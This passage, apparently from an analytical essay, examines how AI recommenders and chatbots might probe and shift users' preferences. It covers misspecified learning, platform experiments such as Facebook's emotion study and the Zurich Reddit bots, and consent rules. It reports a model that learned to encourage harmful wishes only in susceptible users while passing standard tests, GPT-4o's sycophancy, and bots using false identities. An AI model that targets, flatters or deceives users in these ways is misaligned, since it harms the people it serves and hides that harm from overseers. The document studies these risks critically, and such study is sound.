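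The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran call elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation" and cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate. A certainty bonus rewards whichever wording produces the clearest answers, even if that wording leads the user. It could also reward asking repeatedly. Wood and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of questions, but most of their studies asked only one question about intentions or predictions, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that asks every day.

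### Learning which users are susceptible

A chatbot can learn to tell users apart even if its developers reward only approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on simulated ratings like a thumbs up or down. In one setting, the model played a therapist, and only some users gave good ratings when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs.

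When only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model still learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice. It told the two groups apart by cues in the users' background information, even when that information did not say who was gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. In a version where all users were susceptible, mixing safety examples into the training had little effect on the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

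This is evidence of targeting but not of experimentation, because each therapy conversation had a single reply and the model could not try something on a user and watch the result. The ratings also came from another language model, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real users. A system with a moderate shift penalty gains by identifying malleable users so that it can leave them alone, but the experiment does show that a model can also use this knowledge to gain by influencing them.

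### Assistants that expect users to change

Some recent work drops the assumption that a user's type is fixed. *Vision* (2026) argues that an assistant's uncertainty should fall as it observes routines and rise again when circumstances or preferences shift. It also proposes evaluating assistants by how often they interrupt and how easily users can correct them.

A certainty bonus would be a poor choice for such an assistant. Over months of use, it would lose reward whenever a user changed in a way it had not predicted. It could avoid the loss by keeping her to her routines, for instance by suggesting the same restaurants every week.

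Chatbots currently seem to ask users too few questions. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed people 500 dialogues and asked which replies they preferred. When a user's preference was well established, people chose replies that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When the preference had become uncertain, they chose such replies only 8.5% of the time and mostly wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer options. But eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, acted mainly on the old preference in 59% of the uncertain cases.

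In the uncertain cases, the models picked an acceptable reply from a list 82.4% of the time but wrote one themselves only 36.9% of the time. Dey and colleagues then trained models by rewarding them for using the approach people prefer in each situation. This reward does not grow as the assistant becomes more certain, so it gives the assistant less reason to make users predictable. The researchers' benchmark also counts "over-probing" as a failure.

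*AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark with changing preferences, tests a simple rule. At each step, the assistant must decide whether it is unsure about any preference that matters for its next decision. If it is, it must message the user, and otherwise it must act. A separate model checks that the simulated user follows her instructions and does not, for example, accept an option that violates a firm preference.

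Such a check would very likely have stopped the student who preferred stories from declaring, after one suggestion, that she learns best by doing. This keeps the simulated user consistent with her label, but it also makes her harder to influence than a real person might be. The benchmark of Dey and colleagues has a similar limitation because its simulator plans preference changes in advance. It can measure how well an assistant notices a change, but not whether the assistant would cause one.

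## When people do not change as the model says

A simulated user changes only in the ways its designers allow. To find out what real people do, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) paid people to read comics for *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown, balancing trying new options against repeating the best one so far. The standard versions assume that these averages never change, which for a recommender means that a user's liking for each kind of content stays the same throughout.

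### Fifty comics in half an hour

Leqi and colleagues recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 360 who finished, 316 passed the attention checks. Each read 50 comics from five series of different genres and rated every comic from 1 to 9. Most either chose their own genres or let a bandit algorithm choose. The test of fixed preferences uses the other 78, who all read the same 50 comics. Forty cycled through the genres one comic at a time, and 38 read all ten comics of one genre before starting the next.

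If people's liking for a genre is fixed, its average rating should be about the same in both orders. The table gives the average in the mixed order minus the average in blocks:

| Genre | All 78 readers | 33 daily comics readers | 45 less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
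| Liberal politics | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

Leqi and colleagues reshuffled the readers between the two orders 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce differences this large. After they corrected for testing five genres, the overall differences for family comics and both kinds of political comics were significant at the 10% level they had set. So ratings depended on what people had read earlier in a session of less than 30 minutes.

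The experiment does not show that anyone's taste changed for longer than that. Leqi and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely read 50 comics in one sitting and that boredom may have affected the ratings. Boredom would affect the two orders differently, because reading in blocks puts some genres entirely at the end.

The split by reading habit is more striking but less certain. Daily readers rated every genre higher in blocks, while the others rated every genre higher when mixed. For office comics the two effects almost cancel, so a recommender that applied one rule to everybody would estimate that order doesn't matter, which is wrong for both groups. But each comparison is between different people, about 20 on each side, and a few generous raters on one side would raise its scores in all five genres and produce much the same pattern.

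A designer who doesn't assume that preferences are fixed must also choose a rule for how they change. Leqi and colleagues mention that people may tire of what they see repeatedly or may develop a taste for it. The designer decides which possibilities the system will consider, and may leave out the true one.

### A user who changes slowly

The firm-or-malleable example shows what such an omission can do. The system believes half of users are firm and half malleable, and at a penalty weight of 1 it expects to score 3.5 per user by probing. Suppose half really are malleable, but only a quarter are firm. The remaining quarter are slow, meaning that their preferences do not move during a short probe but shift by 30 after a long period on the personalised feed.

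| True type | Share of users | Result of the probe | Feed afterwards | Score per user | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malleable | 1/2 | Shift of 3 | Neutral | −3 | −1.5 |
| Firm | 1/4 | No shift | Personalised | 10 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 1/4 | No shift | Personalised | 10 − 30 = −20 | −5 |

The system actually scores −4 per user, whereas the neutral feed would have scored 0. The expected shift is 9 instead of the 1.5 the system predicts.

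The probe results don't reveal the error, because the system predicts that half of users will move, and half do. After a million users, it would be more confident and would still forecast the next probe correctly. By contrast, a wrong share of malleable users would show up in the probe results, and a wrong choice model would show up in users' choices.

A somewhat heavier penalty, with a weight of 3, does not help either. The system still probes because its expected score is 0.5, but its actual score is −22, and users shift exactly as much as before. If half of all users are malleable, slow users need to make up only about 12% of the total for probing at a weight of 1 to score less than the neutral feed.

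At a weight of 0.5, probing still does less harm than not probing, as it did with two types of user. It lowers the expected shift from 22.5 to 9.

### Where beliefs settle when every candidate is wrong

In the slow-user example the system's model fits the probe data perfectly. More often, a wrong model fits imperfectly, and the system has to choose among candidates that are all somewhat off. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to the posterior as data accumulate. It ends up confined to the candidates closest to the truth, where the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

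$$\mathrm{KL}(f)=\sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the true probability of a result *x*, and *p*_f(*x*) is the probability that candidate *f* gives it. The divergence is zero only if the candidate gives every result its true probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much more flexible models.

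The system can become certain of the closest candidate even when that candidate is far from the truth. Suppose half of users move in a probe, but the system considers only two possibilities, that 30% move or that 60% do. Their divergences from the true rate are 0.087 and 0.020, so the system settles on 60%. After 1,000 users, the odds it gives to 60% over 30% are typically about 10²⁹ to 1, although both figures are false. The posterior measures only how well the candidates fit the data relative to one another, not whether any of them fits well.

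Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never settles. The same happens here if the two candidates are 40% and 60%, which are equally far from the truth. Each user who moves is evidence for one candidate and each who doesn't is evidence for the other, so the odds keep drifting back and forth. After 10,000 users, there is about a 90% chance that the system would be more than 99% sure of one candidate, and later results could make it just as sure of the other.

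### Actions that hide the error

Berk's learner has no influence over its data, but a recommender does, because it sees reactions only to the feeds it shows. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a stable state for learners whose actions affect their data. In this state, the learner's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest fit, among those it considers possible, to the data that those actions produce. If a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles into such a state.

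The system with slow users is in such a steady state if it stops measuring people once it has chosen their feed. Its beliefs match the results of every probe, and its plan is the best one if those beliefs are true. More of the same probes would change neither. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a learner with a wrong model can keep false beliefs even if it never stops experimenting. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to cases where actions change the state of the world, as a feed changes its users. In some of these steady states, the learner believes it has nothing left to learn.

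A wrong model can also have the opposite effect and keep a system experimenting forever. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, give the example of a seller who chooses among three prices and has two theories of demand, both false. The profits are on an arbitrary scale:

| Price | Profit under theory A | Profit under theory B | True average profit |
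|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Low | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

A seller who believes theory A charges the high price. The profit of −1.3 is closer to what theory B predicts, so her belief shifts towards theory B and she lowers the price. Now the profit is closer to what theory A predicts, and her belief shifts back. The middle price would earn more than either, but it would give her no evidence about which theory is true.

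An impatient seller eventually settles on the middle price, but a sufficiently patient one never does, because she keeps expecting a little more evidence to answer the question and raise her later earnings. She earns 1 less on average, indefinitely. If one of her candidate theories were correct, she would learn enough to stop experimenting. A recommender choosing between two personalised feeds and a neutral one could move its users back and forth for the same reason, and would be more likely to do so if it planned further ahead.

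Fudenberg and colleagues argue that Bayes' rule never forces her to reject both theories, however many times she repeats the cycle, because profits are noisy and any sequence of them is possible under either theory. They suggest reading their result as describing what happens until she separately tests her model.

Simpler learners have similar problems. Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm, draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what the algorithm does with two false hypotheses that recommend different actions. If each hypothesis fits better than the other on data from the action it recommends, the algorithm settles on one of them at random. If each fits worse on those data, the algorithm alternates between them forever. If one hypothesis fits better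 whatever the action, the algorithm settles on it, which is good only if it recommends the best action. The paper also finds that, with many hypotheses and under fairly mild conditions, the algorithm usually drops most of them. A platform with many wrong hypotheses about its users would therefore get stuck more often than it would keep switching.

### Why efficient tests can mislead more than random ones

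*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a review, explains that methods that choose their own experiments are especially sensitive to a wrong model because they use the model both to decide which data to collect and to interpret the data.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured the effect in a simulation of preference learning. Simulated people decided whether to accept gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed that people maximise expected utility. When this was true, it learned faster by choosing the most informative gambles than by choosing at random. When the simulated people instead followed prospect theory, which better describes real choices under risk, choosing the most informative gambles led to worse predictions than choosing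 at random. The disadvantage was generally larger the further the learner's model was from the truth.

Better questions cannot make up for a model that is too simple. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which a system learned a person's preferences from comparisons. The system needed 958 random questions to bring its error down to 10%, but 413 when it used the best method of choosing them. When it assumed that preferences were a linear function of the outcomes, its error stayed above 10% even with that method.

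A shift penalty creates a bias of this kind because it penalizes small tests less than large ones. Suppose a feed shifts Alice's taste by the square of the share of sports in it, but the system assumes that the shift is proportional to the share. It tries a feed with 20% sports and measures a shift of 0.04. It then predicts a shift of 0.2 for an all-sports feed, but the actual shift would be 1.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse errors like this one. A model's prediction can be off because even the best version of the model is wrong, and because limited data led the learner to a worse version. The two errors can add up or partly cancel, depending on which data the learner collects. Tang and colleagues therefore choose tests that resemble the conditions in which the model will be used and that are likely to make the errors cancel. In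 their experiments, this worked better than choosing tests only for how informative they were. For a recommender, however, a test that resembles normal use has to show people the feed for as long as they would normally see it.

### Which remedies would catch the slow user?

Sloman and colleagues advise experimenters to test whether their model is misspecified, usually with a predictive check, which compares the model's predictions with what happens. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes robots that run a similar check on how well their hypotheses explain a person's input, and flag what they cannot explain. A check on users who have had the personalised feed for months would catch slow users, because the system expects none of those users to have moved and half have moved by 30. A check on the probe results would miss slow users, because the forecast of those results is exact. The comics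 experiment suggests checking groups of users as well as averages, because the overall result for office comics hid differences of more than half a point in opposite directions.

Another remedy is to make the system learn less from each result. A flattened posterior raises the probability of the data to a power ω below 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$p_\omega(f\mid D)\;\propto\;p(f)\,p(D\mid f)^{\omega}$$

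In the example, this has no effect, because the system assigns probability 0 to a malleable user not moving, and 0 to any positive power is still 0. Suppose instead that the system treats the probe as 99% accurate. If a user does not move, the system then puts the chance that she is malleable at 1%, or at 9% with ω at 0.5. It still shows her the personalised feed, because at a weight of 1 it does so whenever that chance is below a third. ω would have to be below about 0.15 to change the decision, and everyone would then get the neutral feed, even on a platform with no slow users.

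Flattening is more useful for other errors. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses a broader version of it both to choose experiments and to learn from them. In one test, the new method found two hidden objects from signal readings, some of them corrupted, and the standard method did not. However, the paper covers only outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, so it does not address the problem of a slow user.

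Sloman and colleagues found that it also helped to assume more noise than there was. In their simulations with linear models, this removed the disadvantage of choosing tests adaptively, almost entirely because the learner's predictions became less certain. But the learner then needs more data to reach any conclusion, which for a recommender could mean more or larger probes.

A designer could also reserve some probability for every listed type being wrong. This affects the system's choice only if the designer specifies what would happen in that case, such as a later shift of 30 in users who seem firm. If the system gives this case 5% of the total probability, taken from the firm type, it still expects to score 2 by probing, so it probes, but at 12% it does not. The designer can never learn from short probes which figure is right, because firm and slow users react to them identically.

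Setting the penalty by the worst plausible model instead of the average has the same limitation, because somebody must still think to include users who change slowly. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to the choice of experiments.

### Long follow-up and its price

Following users for long enough would reveal the slow type of change, even if nobody had anticipated it. Google did this for advertisements on its search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that people who see poor advertisements become less willing to click on any, but too slowly for an ordinary test to detect. Google therefore showed two groups different advertisements, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from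 what they had seen earlier.

Google also tracked the change over time by comparing long-exposed users with others picked afresh each day to see the same advertisements. Users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. After the long studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, although short tests might have suggested that more advertisements meant more money.

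These measurements were averages over many users. In the example, such averages would be enough to stop the harm, even if the operator could not tell which individuals were slow to shift. Once the system learned that half of the users who seem firm will later shift by 30, it would expect a score of −5 from showing such a user the personalised feed. It would then give everyone the neutral feed and have no more reason to probe.

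Follow-up can correct errors in the other direction too. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment with chatbots that did or did not seek a personal relationship with the user. People at first found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging, but ratings of those chatbots fell by 0.17 percentage points per session, while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. A short test would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their feelings with an AI once were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. The researchers had asked about this choice immediately afterwards, so they ran a month-long study with OpenAI to see how daily use changes people's preferences.

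Following users for longer also means exposing them to the experiment for longer. Suppose slow users shift along a curve like Google's, 30 × (1 − e^(−*t*/100)) after *t* days. A three-day probe shifts them by 0.9, which ordinary variation could easily hide. After 90 days the change is obvious, but by then they have shifted by 17.8.

The number of people the operator follows therefore matters. If every user went through a long trial that earned nothing, the trial would be better than the neutral feed only if the system detected slow users before they had shifted by 4, which takes two weeks on this curve. The operator could instead run the trial on a sample. On a platform with a million users, probing 1,000 and then spending 90 days following those who seem firm would cause a total shift of about 6,000, compared with an eventual shift of about 9 million without the trial.

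If the system's model leaves out slow users, the system expects to learn nothing from such a trial and has no reason to propose one, so the operator would have to require it. If the model gives slow users some probability, the system may gain by running the trial. Reserving that probability is meant to make the system cautious, but it can also give the system a reason to run longer experiments on people.

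The operator also cannot know in advance how long a trial needs to run. A three-month trial would miss users who take a year to start changing. To detect much slower changes, a platform can keep a holdout group of users whom it leaves out of its experiments, and so measure the experiments' combined effect over time. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis uses Facebook's holdout group to study advertising over nine years, because people can take a long time to adjust. Such a long comparison can reveal very slow changes, but by then everyone outside the holdout group has been exposed for just as long.

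## Experiments on platform users and the rules on consent

Long trials and holdout groups need real people, and platforms already experiment on people routinely. Four well-documented cases show what such experiments involve. People designed all four, so none is evidence that an AI system would choose to experiment on users.

### Facebook hides emotional posts

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this changed what they posted. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, describe two parallel experiments. One hid posts containing a positive word, and the other hid posts containing a negative word. Each time a user opened her feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on her ID number, though she could still find it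 on her friend's page. For the control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

The table compares what people wrote with what the control groups wrote. The middle columns show changes in each kind of word as a share of all words, in percentage points:

| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 | −3.3% |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 | −0.3% |

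The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest change in the middle columns amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. None of these changes in emotional words exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argue that the changes still matter, because at Facebook's scale even the smallest corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But counting words is an indirect measure of mood, and a week is too short to show a lasting change.

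Users had to accept Facebook's general data policy to open an account, and Kramer and colleagues treated that acceptance as informed consent. All three researchers helped design the study, and two of them were at Cornell University at the time. Cornell's ethics board nevertheless decided that the project fell outside its rules, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

The study drew wide criticism. The journal's editor-in-chief responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

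### A recommender rewarded for finding new interests

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, report live tests by Google researchers on a platform with billions of users. They tried three ways of making a recommender explore more:

- The first rewarded the recommender for spreading its choices more evenly over the available items.
- The second multiplied the reward by four whenever a user liked an item from a topic she had not engaged with in the past week. A surprising item that she ignored earned nothing extra.
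- The third kept this bonus and also marked such discoveries in the user's history, so that the recommender could follow them up.

Spreading choices more evenly did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of enjoyment, and a stronger version made it slightly worse. The bonus for new interests improved it over a six-week test. In a two-week test, marking the discoveries improved it further and turned significantly more casual users (those active on one to four days a fortnight) into core users. Chen and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects but do not give the numbers.

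They also found that users whose recommender had the bonus engaged with more topics than the control group, and that the gap widened over the six weeks. They interpret this as users continually finding new topics to enjoy. But the recommender may have revealed interests that people already had, or repeated exposure may have created new ones. The bonus is the same either way, while a shift penalty would apply only if the exposure created new interests.

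Google's researchers set the bonus and its size, but the recommender chose which unfamiliar topics to try on each person, so this is the closest of the four cases to a system that chooses its own experiments on users. The paper does not mention any notice to users, request for consent or ethics review.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who finds a comment persuasive awards it a "delta". The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that they commented on 1,061 posts and randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI:

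| Source of the comments | Information or training | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised AI | The post and guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned AI | The post, with training on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | – | 3% | 2–3% |

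Every version was more persuasive than the average human commenter. However, the researchers had to discard 583 of the 1,061 posts, more than half, because they were later deleted. The Decoder gives a broader count of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. A delta records what an author thought at the time and doesn't show whether she still held the new view a month later.

The personalised version was the most intrusive, because a language model guessed an author's personal details from up to 100 of their past posts and comments. The success rate was only about one percentage point higher with personalisation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' instructions to that model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

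Neither the users nor the moderators nor Reddit knew about the experiment. 404 Media reports that some of the AI accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients, or a Black person opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. According to the draft, a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before it was posted, which suggests that the team did not consider such false identities harmful.

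Software made many of the detailed choices. For each post, one model wrote 16 candidate replies, and another compared them in a knockout tournament to pick the one to publish. But the researchers had fixed this procedure, the three versions and the measure of success in advance.

Unlike the Facebook study, this one went before an ethics committee. According to Swissinfo, the committee considered four planned tests in April 2024, and this was the only one that used AI bots. According to the draft, the committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice was not binding.

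Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning, while the university stood by its approval. Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

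### A successful test of a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that before the release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The results were positive. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users had liked it.

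OpenAI does not state how many users took part, whether they knew about the test or how large the difference was. The company chose the test, ran it and reviewed the results itself. It did not announce the update in advance, because it expected users to notice little difference.

The test failed because it measured approval, which flattery can raise. A larger test with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Training had a similar problem because the update added users' ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

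Small tests are meant to limit harm, but a misleading result can lead a company to release a harmful change to everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has since promised to treat poor model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when test results look good, and in some cases to add an early test phase for volunteers.

### AI agents that propose the tests

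By 2026, AI agents had begun to do work that people did in these four cases. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that develop changes to YouTube's recommender. The agents first try ideas on past data, then the best ones go to A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions. On average, the resulting improvements beat 64% of those that people had launched in the previous six months on an overall YouTube metric.

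*A/B Agent* (2026) presents an agent that generates strategies for online shopping recommendations. Each round of tests ran on 10% of the platform's real traffic, with a control group of the same size, and measured outcomes such as sales, clicks and watch time. The agent in *CORAL* (2026) continually intervenes in a live recommender, observes the effects and adapts its next decisions.

Other developers keep people in charge of live tests. In *MLE Agents* (2026), people set the objectives, review the final model and control the online experiment. In one such experiment, search volume rose by 0.23%, and the human team had never tried several of the agent's changes. The agent in *AutoLR* (2026) works on its own only until it has tested a candidate on past data and packaged it for review. *RecSys Factory* (2026) confines agents to fixed decision points, and each business team's own system runs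 the A/B tests.

These agents look for a better product and don't aim to learn how a person's preferences change. But an agent that can choose live interventions and observe the results has most of what it needs to test people for that purpose. If its objective included a penalty for expected preference shifts, it could also have an incentive to do so.

Meta already uses software that selects actions for individual accounts and keeps exploring, though its purpose is to counter suspected abuse on Instagram and Facebook. The system, described in *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025), can do nothing, require a puzzle that is hard for bots, block a request or take other steps. It learns from the results which response works best for each kind of account. In tests against the automated copying of user data, it reduced abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook,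 with no measured harm to ordinary use.

The system accounts only for the harms that its designers measure. When Meta noticed signs that the system was acting against too many people on the mobile website, engineers added a new measure of user experience, and the number of people leaving fell by 68%. A consent requirement would need exceptions for cases like this, since few people who run abusive accounts would agree to a test of what stops them.

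### Is a test worse than an untested policy?

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even when those are low. On her view, Facebook's users should have been informed even though the experiment changed about one word for every five people, because they were doing something for Facebook and the researchers without knowing it.

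Defenders of these experiments reply that companies and governments impose untested policies on people without consent all the time. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections could print safety instructions on doctors' badges, put them on posters, or randomly assign patients to rooms with one or the other and compare the results. People often found the comparison inappropriate even though they accepted giving either option to everyone. Meyer and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the comparison exposes nobody to anything worse than the accepted options and shows which one works.

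It is less clear how many people object to experimentation itself. In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. If that is right, many people who object to an experiment are objecting to something it does to people.

Meyer and colleagues' defence requires that both options be acceptable and that everyone would get one of them without the experiment. It fits OpenAI's test fairly well, since the likely alternative was to launch the update without testing it on users. It also fits Google's test if Google's ordinary recommender and the more adventurous one are both acceptable. The defence is weaker for Facebook, because the company had no evident plan to hide cheerful posts from everyone. It fits the Zurich study worst, since nobody on r/ChangeMyView would have read the AI-written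 comments without the experiment.

The same condition applies in the firm-or-malleable example, where probing protects malleable users only if the system would otherwise give everyone the personalised feed.

The Zurich researchers also argued in their draft that earlier studies of AI persuasion mostly relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, which could bias the results. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they also argued that their work could help communities protect themselves from malicious uses of AI. These are reasons to run a realistic test, but they don't justify inventing a rape survivor. The researchers could have tested whether AI arguments persuade people without using false identities.

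### When asking for consent biases the result

Consent can bias a result even if nobody behaves differently during the test, because the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose half of a platform's users are malleable, and 60% of firm users agree to a probe but only 20% of malleable users do. Then a quarter of the volunteers are malleable, compared with two thirds of those who refused. If the operator assumes that the proportion is the same in both groups, then at a penalty weight of 1 it expects the personalised feed to score an average of 2.5 for the users who refused, and shows it to all of them. The feed actually scores an average of −10 for these users and shifts their preferences by an average of 20.

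This is a real problem, but it does not prove that the operator should skip consent. The harm comes from applying the volunteers' results to people who refused to take part. The operator could instead give those people the neutral feed, which does not change anyone's preferences. It would then lose the 10 points it could have earned from each firm user who refused. An operator whose product has no harmless default would not have this option.

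### Who bears the burden

Even when an experiment is useful, the people who benefit may not be the ones it was run on. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. A system that served only the current user would give her the option that looked best, but a system that explores tries another because the result might help later users.

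Suppose the system in the firm-or-malleable example, at a penalty weight of 1, probes one user to set the feeds of 1,000 similar users, including her. If those users are malleable, the probe shifts only her preferences, and the other 999 get the neutral feed they would have had anyway. Probing more people distributes the burden more fairly but can increase the total, since each malleable person probed adds another shift.

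Raghavan and colleagues also show that the presence of a large group can make things worse for a small one. In their example, a common learning algorithm gives driving directions to a majority and a minority of drivers. If the algorithm serves only the minority, the minority's loss compared with the best possible directions stays below a fixed limit, however many drivers there are. If it serves everyone, the minority's loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of drivers, so 100 times as many drivers means at least about ten times the loss.

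More data can therefore lead to worse decisions for some people, even when one policy would be best for everybody. In a slightly different version of the example, the majority's presence helps the minority by as much as it hurt them in the first. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes. But when users are varied enough, an algorithm that never deliberately explores does almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears.

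Their model assumes that the algorithm's choices do not change what people want. If probes also shift preferences, a minority of users could lose more than a few good recommendations. An average effect, like the ones in the Facebook study, would not reveal that loss.

### The Common Rule: research, but rarely companies

The main US regulations on human research are the Common Rule, which about 20 federal departments and agencies share. It requires independent review and, in most cases, informed consent for research that these agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply similar standards to their other research. The Common Rule usually doesn't cover a company that experiments on its own users with its own money. Maryland is an exception because a 2002 state law extends the federal rules to all human research there, whoever pays for it.

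The rules also let a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. A board might well have waived consent for the Facebook study, but someone outside the company would at least have considered the risk, and the board could have required Facebook to inform users afterwards.

Probes that an AI system chose itself might not count as research under the Common Rule, even at a federally funded university. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A recommender that tests Alice in order to choose her feed produces knowledge about one person, for use on that person. The same probe would be more likely to count as research if a scientist planned to publish what it showed about people in general, although it would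 affect Alice in the same way.

Review boards usually approve a written protocol that states what will happen to participants. A system that chooses each probe based on a user's latest reactions cannot state in advance which probes each user will get. Adaptive trials in medicine partly solve a similar problem. In these trials, a computer changes patients' chances of getting each treatment as results come in. Boards approve them because the researchers specify the treatments, the rule for adjusting the chances and the conditions for stopping. A board could similarly review which probes a recommender may use and when it must stop. This would be harder for a chatbot, which can phrase a probe in countless ways.

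### The DETOUR Act: consent for experiments on groups

US senators have proposed consent rules for companies in the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act. They introduced it in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but it has not become law. It would bar online services with more than 100 million monthly users from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent. These services would also have to set up independent review boards with the power to reject such research, and tell users at least every 90 days about any experiments run on them to increase engagement or sales.

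The bill would have covered a study like Facebook's, but its duties would not have applied to the Zurich researchers, because they did not run a large online service. It is unclear whether OpenAI's test, which compared two versions of a chatbot, would count as a behavioural experiment or as ordinary product testing. The bill defines behavioural research broadly, and platforms run so many tests that asking for consent to each one could lead people to click "agree" without reading.

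A system that designs a separate experiment for each user might escape the consent requirement, because it never divides users into groups. A court could decide that a single user counts as a group, or that the system forms groups whenever it treats users with firm preferences differently from users with malleable ones. Lawmakers could remove this doubt by requiring consent for any deliberate experiment on a user, whether or not it involves groups.

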